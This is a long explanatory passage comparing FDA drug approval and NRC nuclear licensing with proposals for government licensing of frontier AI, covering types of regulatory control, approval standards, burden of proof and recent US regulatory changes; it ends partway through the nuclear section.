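# Government veto power over an industry: drug, nuclear and aviation licensing compared with proposals for frontier AI

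## What it means for an agency to hold a veto over an industry

An agency has veto authority over an industry when it has the legal power to stop an activity, either by withholding a required permission or by ordering the activity to stop. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may go on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a power company may build and run a reactor, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft design may enter service and whether an airline may operate. In most other industries, a company may make and sell what it likes without first getting an agency's permission, and the law deals with any harm afterwards.

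Lawmakers, researchers and AI companies now disagree about whether government should have such authority over the most capable AI models, and the three agencies are the precedents people usually cite. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how US courts would treat controls on AI, takes the FAA as a pattern for certification, the FDA for review in stages and the NRC for accident prevention. How far these precedents apply to AI depends on what each agency can forbid and when. The word "regulation" is too loose to specify this, since it covers at least five different arrangements.

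### Five kinds of control

Suppose a company has designed a room heater that burns a new liquid fuel and is cheap to run. Its engineers think it is safe, but nobody has run one for ten winters, and a worn seal might let carbon monoxide into the room.

Under prior approval, selling the heater is illegal until the agency approves it. The company files its test results and waits while the agency's staff study them and perhaps ask for more, whether that takes four months or four years. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit roughly as permission that an agency grants at its discretion, subject to court review, to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit.

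Under notice-and-wait, the company tells the agency on March 1 that it plans to start selling the heater. It can do so 90 days later, on May 30, unless the agency has objected. The agency can still block the heater, but its staff must spot the problem and object within those 90 days.

When the agency can only issue stop orders, the heaters go on sale immediately, without anyone's permission. If people report poisonings, the agency or a court can order sales to halt. But someone in government has to find the evidence first, and by then people already have the heaters in their bedrooms.

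Under self-certification, the agency writes a standard, such as a limit on carbon monoxide in a closed room after a heater has run for eight hours, and the company tests its own product and declares that it passes. The United States regulates car safety this way. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve vehicle types. The maker certifies that the car meets the federal standards, and must notify owners and provide a remedy if a safety defect is found later. The law requires those standards to use objective terms, and the system probably couldn't work otherwise, because a company can't usefully certify that its own product is "safe enough".

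Disclosure is the least demanding requirement for the company, which must publish its test results and report accidents but is free to sell the heater. Neither disclosure nor self-certification is a veto, though an agency can later base a stop order on the facts they provide.

Small changes of wording can move a law from one of these types to another. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates industrial chemicals, originally used notice-and-wait for new substances. The older text of the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* barred a company from manufacturing a new substance unless it had given at least 90 days' notice. In 2016 Congress changed this to prior approval. Under the current text, the company still gives notice, but the EPA must also review it and make a determination. As the EPA explained to companies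 in *The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016), a new chemical now needs an affirmative finding before it can go to market.

The change also means that companies have to wait when the EPA is slow. Before 2016, a company could generally start production once its review period had run out. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that the EPA still overruns the 90 days and had a backlog of 571 new-chemical submissions on June 1, 2026.

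The EPA long had much weaker power over chemicals already on the market. According to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' report on the reform bill, *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2015), the agency could restrict an existing chemical only if it found an unreasonable risk and then chose the "least burdensome" remedy. When it tried to ban asbestos from most products, a federal appeals court struck down the rule, partly because of flawed methodology, and by 2015 the EPA had not used the power again. Even ordering tests was difficult, because the agency first had to make a finding that often depended on the missing test results. It required tests for only about 200 chemicals in almost 40 years. The committee wanted a new law and had reason to dwell on failures, but the court ruling and the count are matters of record. The EPA had less power over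 asbestos because it was already on the market, though it is hardly safer than the average new solvent.

This bears on whether a stop order can substitute for prior approval. *Approval Regulation* (Carpenter 2009), a set of lecture slides by a political scientist who studies the FDA, describes approval regulation as a "partial or full veto over product entry" and adds that the ability to remove products rapidly can approximate it. The asbestos case suggests that the speed of removal matters a great deal.

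A single agency may use several types at once. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that the agency matches its demands on medical devices to the risk, with "premarket approval" for high-risk devices and "premarket notification" for many others. Despite its name, the notification route is also a form of prior approval as defined above, because a device still needs the FDA's clearance before sale.

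### Eight questions to ask of any veto

The type of control only partly determines its effect on an industry. One prior-approval system can barely slow an industry while another nearly closes it. Eight questions help identify the differences between such systems.

1. What does the veto cover? The trigger is the fact that brings a product or firm under it, such as intended use or type of material. A heater law might reach every device that burns fuel indoors, or only those with new fuels.
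2. At what stage does it bite? The company might need permission to light a prototype, to sell the first heater, or only to go on selling after an accident.
3. What is the approval standard, meaning the test an applicant must meet? "Substantial evidence" that a drug works and "adequate protection" of the public from a reactor are two real ones.
4. Who has the burden of proof? Either the applicant must make the case for permission or the agency must make the case for refusal.
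5. What is the default rule? This is what the law provides if the agency does not decide in time.
6. What are the exemptions? Existing products, small firms, research and military uses are common candidates.
7. How can the agency withdraw permission once it has given it?
8. Who reviews the decision, and how closely?

A scope limit is any legal limit on what a veto covers, the grounds for using it, how long it lasts, or who reviews it.

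Whether a product is approved depends on both the approval standard and who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the standard for the heater is fewer than one dangerous leak in 10,000 heater-years, and the company has tested it for 5,000 heater-years with no leaks. Those results show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 6 in 10,000 (three divided by the number of years observed, a standard approximation). To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 heater-years without a leak. The existing tests are therefore too short to prove either that the heater meets the standard or that it fails, and evidence is normally this thin for any new technology. With the same evidence, the heater stays off the market if the burden of proof is on the company and goes on sale if it is on the agency.

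Default rules attract less attention than standards, although Congress was arguing over one in 2026. A House draft, which Hill Heat (2026) summarises, would make the head of the EPA explain every missed deadline on a new chemical in writing, a duty the Administrator could not delegate, but the company would still have to wait. A Senate draft caused more alarm, and specialists disagreed about what would happen under it if the EPA did not act in time. Senator Alex Padilla feared that it would let chemicals through when an understaffed EPA could not finish its analysis, and Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, compared that outcome to the 1976 law. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, in *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*, could find no way for a chemical to reach the market because the agency had not acted,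 apart from one special "stewardship pathway". The firm is not neutral, since its director of chemistry testified at the hearing for an industry coalition.

Under the US *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency must generally give a licence holder written notice of a problem and a chance to correct it before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence. This does not apply if the violation is wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. The same section says that if a holder applies in good time to renew a licence for a continuing activity, the licence does not expire until the agency has decided, so delay tends to protect established firms while hurting newcomers.

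A company can also challenge an agency's delay in court, at least in principle, because the Act defines agency action to include a "failure to act" as well as rules, orders and licences.

### From single decisions to power over an industry

The FDA decides on individual drugs, the NRC on individual plants, and the FAA on individual aircraft types and operators. None of them rules on a whole industry, and a refusal does not affect any other drug, plant or airline. Calling this power a veto over an industry may therefore seem an exaggeration.

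An agency's veto gives it power over a whole industry partly because firms can't avoid it. Every firm that wants to sell a new drug needs approval from the same agency, so a change in what that agency accepts changes what all of them do. Most of the effect comes before any ruling. Carpenter models the process as a game in which the firm first chooses whether to run another experiment, submit the product or withdraw it, and the regulator approves or rejects only after a submission. A firm that expects a refusal may never apply, so counting refusals will understate the agency's influence, possibly by a lot.

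The cost of applying for approval also affects which companies are in the industry. Biber and Ruhl describe permits as barriers to entry. Much of the expense is fixed, in paperwork, legal fees and data collection, so it is a greater burden on small firms, and companies that have been through the process before find it easier the next time. On this view, an agency can concentrate an industry in fewer firms without intending to.

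Carpenter argues that approval regulation "also makes a market". When buyers can't tell good products from bad, some stay away, and a gatekeeper that keeps out the worst products gives them a reason to return. If so, regulation could increase consumption and even innovation, though it is usually expected to reduce both. Carpenter cites the economic historian Marc Law, who found that Americans bought more food after food regulation began in the early twentieth century. For drugs, Carpenter had only observational evidence and thought it too early to say whether the same was true. The idea is plausible where buyers worry mainly about hidden quality, but less relevant where the product harms people who never bought it.

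The effect of a refusal also depends on how many firms and products an industry has. Refusing one drug among thousands does little to the pharmaceutical industry as a whole. In frontier AI, where a handful of firms each have one or two leading products, refusing a single product could set back a whole company, and a few refusals would amount to a pause for the field.

### Where a veto could fall in the life of an AI model

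A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training runs for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, adjusting these numbers until the model predicts text and other data well. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and refuse certain requests.

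The usual measure of scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model with one trillion parameters, all of them active, and 20 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier developers sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate training compute before they begin, which makes it a convenient trigger for a veto over training. But it measures only effort, and before training nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

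Developers test a model both during and after training, looking for general ability and for dangerous skills such as breaking into computer systems. They may also let outsiders test it, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. An agency deciding whether to allow the model's release would get much of its evidence from these tests.

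The next stage, internal use, has no good parallel in the heater story. Before releasing a model, or without ever releasing it, a developer can use it inside the company to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Unlike heaters in a warehouse, which poison nobody, a model in internal use is already running, often with access to the company's own systems.

A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights and let customers send requests to its machines through an application programming interface (API), which lets it cut off access later, by choice or under a stop order. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. A stop order issued after that can still bind the developer, but it can't recall the copies.

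Mark and Scher consider requiring permission for training, the release of weights and API access. They don't list internal use, so a developer that trained a model and kept it for itself would need permission only for the training. A full veto would also cover internal use, because it is the power to refuse permission at every stage, from training to release, on broad safety grounds. Carpenter uses the phrase more narrowly, for control over market entry alone.

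There are three main positions on what power government should have over frontier AI. Supporters of a full licence would require developers to get permission both to train a frontier model and to release it. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) urges "earnest consideration" of approval regulation, which falls into this category. Supporters of a narrow power to block would let developers proceed unless the government can show that a particular model poses a grave danger of a kind the law specifies. Opponents of any veto would rely on voluntary testing, disclosure and the ordinary law that applies once somebody has done harm.

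## How drug approval works and where the FDA's power stops

The FDA is the standard example of prior approval, but it has that power for only part of a drug's life. The agency has no say over early laboratory work. It has 30 days to object to the first human trial, and the company can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. After that, the FDA must make the case for removing the drug from sale. Most of the rules are in section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. The powers formally belong to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who delegates nearly all of them to the FDA.

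### From the laboratory to the first patients

A company doesn't need the FDA's permission to make a compound or to test it on cells and animals. Section 355 bars the company only from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application.

To test the compound on people, the company has to ship it to hospitals, so it needs an exemption from that ban. It files an investigational new drug application (IND), which describes the planned trial, the drug's chemistry and manufacture, and the results of earlier tests. The law used to require that those include animal tests. In 2022, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *New drugs*, Congress replaced the references to animals with "nonclinical tests", a term that also covers work on cells and computer models.

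At this stage, a company notifies the FDA and waits. Under the FDA's internal procedures, an IND takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it, unless the agency clears the trial sooner or orders a "clinical hold". The agency doesn't usually send a letter of approval, according to UNC's *U.S. Investigational New Drug Application → IND Application Process*, so a company that has heard nothing by day 30 can begin. For the trial, the company also needs the participants' consent and the approval of an ethics board, which is usually independent of the FDA.

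A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays a trial or halts one under way, in whole or in part. The head of the FDA division reviewing the drug normally makes the decision. Under FDA's *IND application procedures clinical hold*, the order can go out by telephone, with a written explanation within 30 days. Staff try to settle the problem with the company first, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) lists a need for more safety data and doubts about product quality among the common reasons for a hold. The company gets no hearing beforehand. The law allows such an abrupt power here and not later, probably in part because the company has no sales to lose yet.

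Trials usually run in three phases. In Phase 1, the company gives the drug to 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In Phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, and the company looks for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. The company doesn't need a new approval for each phase, but the FDA can impose a hold at any time.

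The company can also ask the FDA to agree in writing to the design and size of its main trials. Under section 355, the agency can't change that agreement after testing begins without the company's consent, unless the director of the reviewing division finds a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug. A Phase 3 trial can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so companies have good reason to want its design settled in advance.

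### The application and the decision

If the trials go well, the company files a marketing application with full reports of its studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. By law, the FDA then has 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing on whether it is approvable, unless the two agree on a longer period.

Since 1992 companies have paid the FDA fees to review their applications, and in return the agency has committed itself to target dates, which serve as the working deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the target is a decision within 10 months after a 60-day filing check, or six months if the drug gets priority review. This is roughly 12 or eight months from submission. If the agency misses its target or the statutory deadline,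 the drug stays off the market, so the default works against the company here, although it favours the company at the trial stage.

The FDA rarely issues a formal refusal. Instead, it sends a "complete response letter" listing the problems with the application, and the company can fix them, withdraw the application or ask for a hearing. A company that receives a formal refusal can appeal to a federal court of appeals within 60 days, but the court must accept the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The refusal normally stands during the appeal.

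*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the trade association BIO and two data firms, estimated that about 91% of applications for approval eventually succeeded. But a drug entering Phase 1 had only a 7.9% chance of being approved. 52% of drugs moved on from Phase 1, 29% from Phase 2 and 58% from Phase 3. The FDA's drug centre approved 50 entirely new drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025.

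These figures fit Carpenter's point that most of a veto's effect comes before any ruling, but they can't show how large that effect is. Companies abandon many drugs because they fail in patients, and would presumably abandon some of those without an FDA. They drop others because they expect a refusal or can't afford to produce the evidence the FDA requires. The success rates don't separate the two groups.

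### How two laws created the veto

Congress built this system in stages, usually after a disaster. The 1906 Food and Drugs Act banned adulterated and misbranded medicines but required no approval. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had made with a poisonous solvent and had not tested for safety. The next year Congress required companies to test new drugs for safety before selling them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*.

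Under the 1938 law, though, a company only had to file an application and wait. The application took effect on the 60th day unless the FDA acted, and the agency could postpone that date to no more than 180 days after filing. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, kept finding it incomplete, and each time the company resubmitted it, the 60-day period started again. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. If Kelsey had let one of those 60-day periods run out, the company could have sold thalidomide across the United States.

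Congress responded in October 1962 by reversing the default, so that a company had to wait for the FDA's approval however long it took. It also required proof that a drug works, though this requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. According to a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, the FDA must refuse an application, and withdraw any earlier approval, when "substantial evidence" of effectiveness is lacking.

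Drugs already on sale also had to pass the new test, because the FDA had to withdraw approval from those that failed. The review took about two decades, and by 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 older products ineffective. The EPA was far less successful with chemicals that were already on the market in 1976. One difference is that the 1962 law required manufacturers to prove that their old drugs worked.

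### What a company has to prove

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-781* (1962) set the definition of substantial evidence still in force: "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. A well-controlled trial compares results with the drug to results without it. Patients sometimes recover on their own or feel better after a dummy pill, and doctors who know who got the drug may see the improvement they hope for.

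The company must also show that the drug is safe. Since every drug has side effects, the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label. A cancer drug can meet this standard with side effects that would disqualify a blood-pressure pill.

The company bears the burden of proof throughout. Under section 355, the FDA must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. If the company disagrees with the agency about effectiveness, it must support its request for a hearing with adequate and well-controlled studies, under the rules in FDA's *New drug and antibiotic regulations part 4*.

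The FDA generally read the 1962 law as requiring two trials, because the text says "investigations" in the plural. The statistical case for a second trial is strong. A trial normally counts as a success if a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of doing as well. The chance that a useless drug would succeed in two independent trials is therefore at most 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600.

But the share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many good candidates enter the trials. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter trials, 100 of them work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If each drug had one trial, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones would pass, so a fifth of the successes would be false. If each had to pass two trials, 81 working drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless drug would get through. The second trial screens out nearly all the remaining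 useless drugs, but it also rejects nine working ones and takes time and money. If 500 of the 1,000 candidates worked, fewer than 3% of the successes from a single trial would be false.

A single trial is therefore much more convincing when there is already good reason to expect the drug to work. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results for the same drug in a closely related disease.

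### What the veto doesn't cover

Whether the FDA can regulate a substance as a drug depends on its intended use. A substance is a drug if its maker intends it to treat or prevent disease or, unless it is a food, to affect how the body works. The FDA judges intent mainly from what the maker claims, so the same powder can be a drug or not depending on its label.

Under a 1994 law, companies can sell dietary supplements without FDA approval. A herbal capsule can be sold with the claim that it "supports heart health", but a claim that it treats heart disease would make it a drug. For some new ingredients, the company must give the FDA 75 days' notice. Otherwise the agency can act only after sales begin, and the government must prove that a supplement is unsafe. The FDA proposed limits on the stimulant ephedra in 1997, after reports of heart attacks and strokes, but didn't ban supplements containing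 it until 2004.

The FDA also has little control over doctors. Once the blood-pressure pill is on sale, a doctor can prescribe it for migraine, although the company can't market it for that use without further approval. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that such "off-label" prescribing made up 21% of the uses of common drugs in 2001, and that most of it had little or no scientific support. The FDA controls entry to the market quite tightly, but after that it applies its approval standard only to the uses a company chooses to submit.

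Nor can the agency reject a drug because it costs too much, since price isn't among the statute's grounds for refusal.

Compounding, in which a pharmacist mixes a medicine for a particular patient, is exempt from FDA approval under certain conditions. The exemption makes sense for a child who can't swallow tablets, but some pharmacies grew to operate more like drug manufacturers. In 2012 contaminated steroid injections from one in Massachusetts caused an outbreak of fungal infections, with 753 cases and 64 deaths by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's count. Congress responded in 2013 with federal standards for large compounders that choose to register with the FDA, but it still didn't require them to get approval for each product.

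The FDA's largest attempt to expand its authority failed. In 1996 it declared that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it, because manufacturers intended them to affect the body. The tobacco companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency. The majority reasoned that if cigarettes came under the drug law, the FDA would have to ban them, because it had already found them unsafe. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, all written on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale.

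The dissenters thought that cigarettes plainly fitted the statute's definition and that the FDA had enough discretion over remedies to avoid a ban. Even so, the ruling shows the difficulty of applying an old veto to a new product, because the FDA's power was too strong for an industry that Congress wanted to restrict but keep. In 2009 Congress gave the agency separate authority over tobacco, including prior approval for many new products, but forbade it to ban cigarettes outright.

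### Looser and faster approval

Congress and the FDA have created ways around the full process for urgent cases. One is accelerated approval, which began in 1992 and lets a company seek approval for a drug for a serious disease using a "surrogate endpoint". This is a result, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company then has to confirm the benefit in a further trial.

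This bargain gives companies little reason to hurry with the follow-up trial, and the FDA can be slow to act when that trial fails. The agency gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, held a hearing in 2022 and withdrew the drug in April 2023, about four years after the trial failed. In December 2022 Congress shortened the withdrawal procedure and let the agency require the follow-up trial to be under way before approval.

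Regular approval can also rely on surrogates. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a 2026 *JAMA* study which found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals, based on surrogates, of new uses for existing drugs. Regular approval doesn't automatically require a company to confirm the benefit later.

Emergency use authorisation is looser still. Once the Secretary has declared that an emergency justifies it, the FDA can allow an unapproved product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. The first Covid-19 vaccine reached Americans this way in December 2020, eight months before its full approval. The FDA can also revoke an authorisation quickly. It authorised hydroxychloroquine for some Covid-19 patients in March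 2020 and revoked the authorisation in June, without the kind of hearing that delayed Makena's withdrawal.

### Taking an approved drug off the market

The FDA must normally give notice and offer a hearing before it withdraws full approval of a drug. It also needs new evidence that the drug is unsafe, or new information showing that proof of its safety or effectiveness is lacking.

In an emergency, section 355 lets the Secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health", with an expedited hearing afterwards. The Secretary can't delegate this decision, even to the FDA commissioner. Secretaries have hardly ever used the power. The best-known case is phenformin, a diabetes drug suspended in 1977.

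The case of the painkiller Vioxx showed a gap in the FDA's powers between doing nothing and withdrawing a drug. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. In 2000 its maker, Merck, gave the agency results from a trial in which about 4,000 patients took Vioxx and about as many took naproxen, an older painkiller. There were 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and four in the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, and nobody could rule that out because the trial had no placebo group.

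In February 2001 an FDA advisory committee recommended adding the findings on heart risk to Vioxx's label. The new label came out 14 months later, after long negotiations. Sandra Kweder, a senior official in the FDA's drug centre, told a Senate committee in 2005 that the agency couldn't dictate a label's wording. It also generally couldn't order a company to run a new safety trial after a regular approval. It could threaten to withdraw Vioxx, but many patients found the drug easier on the stomach than other painkillers, and the evidence was still in dispute. Merck itself took Vioxx off the market in September 2004, when a placebo-controlled trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

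In 2007 Congress gave the FDA new powers to order studies after approval when it has a safety concern, to require label changes on a short timetable, and to impose safety plans that restrict, for instance, who may prescribe a drug. Amendment notes collected by Counsel Stack show that Congress extended the labelling power in 2018 to cover evidence that a drug works less well than expected.

These powers would have helped with Vioxx, but perhaps less than they seem to. The placebo-controlled trial that settled the question began in 2000, so a trial ordered that year might not have finished much sooner. An earlier label warning would probably have helped more.

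### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The text of the approval standard has barely changed since 1997, but the FDA now applies it differently. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the number of supporting studies fell steadily, with one study the most common number from 2017 onwards.

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior deputy, Vinay Prasad, made a single trial the official default for drug approval. They announced the end of the "two-trial dogma" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, BioPharma Dive reported. The agency can still ask for a second trial, for example when it is unclear how a drug works or when its effects are short-lived. Investors wanted to know when it would do so, which analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution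 but a Potentially Risky Evolution* called "a key unknown".

Others, including former FDA officials in Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The International Bar Association's *FDA’s Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* argued that a change this large belonged in formal guidance, with a draft for public comment. Makary resigned on May 12, 2026, and Turow (2026), in *FDA Leadership Upheaval*, warned drug companies that a successor could easily reverse policies made by press release, podcast and journal article.

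In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told Representative Diana DeGette that two other articles by Makary and Prasad, one on a type of cancer therapy and one on personalised medicines, were not FDA policy, according to *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

The one-trial policy lasted better because the agency had already put it into a formal draft. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), issued in June, offers companies two main ways to rely on one trial. They can back it with strong outside evidence, usually from trials in a related disease or of similar drugs. Or they can run a "highly persuasive" trial, with a large effect on an outcome such as survival, and support it with early-phase results. Under the draft, the usual 2.5% threshold may be too weak for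 a single trial when there was little prior reason to expect success, but the agency may accept a looser threshold for serious or rare diseases.

Lawyers at Arnold & Porter, in *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026), read the draft as replacing the default of two trials with a single trial, which had been the exception. The draft isn't binding, and comments closed on September 22, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single Trial Drug Approvals*. Fewer trials usually mean fewer patients, and a trial large enough to prove that a drug works may be too small or too short to show that it is safe. The FDA acknowledges this and may ask for more safety data.

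Makary also tried to speed up decisions with a voucher scheme, launched in June 2025, for drugs that served national priorities, including affordability. It aimed to cut reviews from the usual 10 to 12 months to one or two. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 22 vouchers and 12 approvals, several of them at least eight months early. The legal standard for approval stayed the same, but critics suspected favouritism towards companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example on prices. Meeting those demands may therefore have affected which companies waited, even though failing to meet them can't justify refusing a drug. In November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the scheme, which the health department denied. The agency also seemed to have stopped publishing complete response letters for the time being,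 according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

Other efforts to speed up drug development continued after Makary left. In September, the FDA launched a pilot that pairs companies with research institutions to start human trials sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). In October, it announced a new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). The agency still had no permanent commissioner on December 1, when Gardner (2026) reported its latest change of leadership in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*.

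## How nuclear licensing works and where the NRC's power stops

The NRC's veto applies earlier than the FDA's, because a power company needs permission before it starts to build a reactor. Under the U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015), nobody in the United States may manufacture, acquire, possess or use a reactor without a licence, with an exception for the military.

Unlike the drug industry, nuclear power had no free market before the government held a veto. Congress made reactors a government monopoly in 1946, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies enter the industry only under licence. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress broke it up and gave its regulatory role to the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

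### From application to operation

A utility can't pour a nuclear reactor's foundations until the NRC grants a construction permit or a limited authorisation for that early work. Without a licence, it can design the plant, test the pumps and heat a mock-up of the core with electricity. It can also clear the land, dig the pit and put up an office on the site.

The oldest route, Part 50 of the NRC's rules, requires a construction permit and then an operating licence. For the permit, the company files a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental report and evidence that it can pay for the project. NRC engineers study these and send written questions. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of questions at 4,000 for the first small reactor design from NuScale, an Oregon company. NuScale was still redesigning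 its emergency cooling valves during the review, so the staff had to repeat some of their work. When the plant is nearly finished, the company files a final safety analysis and applies for the operating licence, which lasts up to 40 years.

The first step, a construction permit, doesn't settle whether the reactor will be safe to run. Labour unions challenged the permit for a reactor near Detroit because the AEC had postponed that finding, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit 7–2 in 1961. The majority reasoned that the company was building at its own risk and that the agency could still refuse an operating licence. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions on a plant, momentum would favour the company, because no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that can't be used.

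Companies worried that they might finish a plant and never run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was complete by the mid-1980s, but the county and state refused to take part in emergency planning. The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in 1989, after its owner had agreed to close it.

That year the NRC added Part 52, under which it makes most of its decisions before construction. A reactor designer can have a standard design certified once, for use at many sites. A utility can then apply for a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation and lists the inspections and tests the finished plant must pass. The NRC must find that the plant has passed them before the utility loads fuel. Two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia received combined licences in 2012 and permission to load fuel in August 2022 and July 2023.

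Both routes developed around large reactors cooled by ordinary water. Part 53, which the NRC published on March 30, 2026, is an optional third route for any technology. Applicants must still show through analysis, tests, prototypes or operating experience that each safety feature will work, but they have more freedom in how they meet the safety criteria. Dave and colleagues argue that Part 53 changes what the NRC reviews but leaves the slow exchange of documents unchanged.

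| Project | Permission | Applied | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | Combined licences | March 2008 | February 2012 |
| NuScale, 50-megawatt design | Design certification | December 2016 | January 2023 |
| Kairos Hermes test reactor, Tennessee | Construction permit | Autumn 2021 | December 2023 |
| NuScale, 77-megawatt design | Standard design approval | January 2023 | May 2025 |
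| TerraPower Kemmerer 1, Wyoming | Construction permit | March 2024 | March 2026 |

The recent reviews were faster, but the permissions differ too much for a strict comparison. Neither of NuScale's approvals allows anyone to build a plant, and TerraPower still needs an operating licence.

### Hearings

Until December 2026, the Atomic Energy Act required the NRC to hold a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objected. The commissioners used these hearings to question their own staff's review. The NRC loosened the procedure in April with its rule *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), and Congress then went further. The U.S. Congress' *Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act* (2025), as introduced, let the NRC issue a permit after 30 days' notice if no affected person asked for a hearing. Congress added this bill and three other nuclear bills to a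 broader permitting law, according to the *NIA Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports advanced reactors. The president signed that law on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

People whose interests a plant may affect can still demand a hearing, but they must raise a specific objection, and a panel of the NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board decides whether to admit it. In January 2026 a board let an environmental group contest four small reactors that Dow and the reactor company X-energy want to build in Seadrift, Texas. The board admitted the group's objection about the project's finances, according to ExchangeMonitor's *San Antonio Waterkeeper group allowed to intervene in Texas SMR case*.

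Such hearings often took years, partly because they waited for the staff to finish its technical review. Under a rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), they will start soon after the board admits an objection, and the NRC aims to finish most within about a year. Objectors may therefore have to argue before seeing the staff's full analysis.

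Only parties to an NRC licensing proceeding can challenge the resulting licence in court. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Texas and a landowning company couldn't sue to overturn a licence for a nuclear waste store because neither had become a party, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Someone the NRC refuses to admit can appeal only against that refusal.

### "Adequate protection" and the cost of safety

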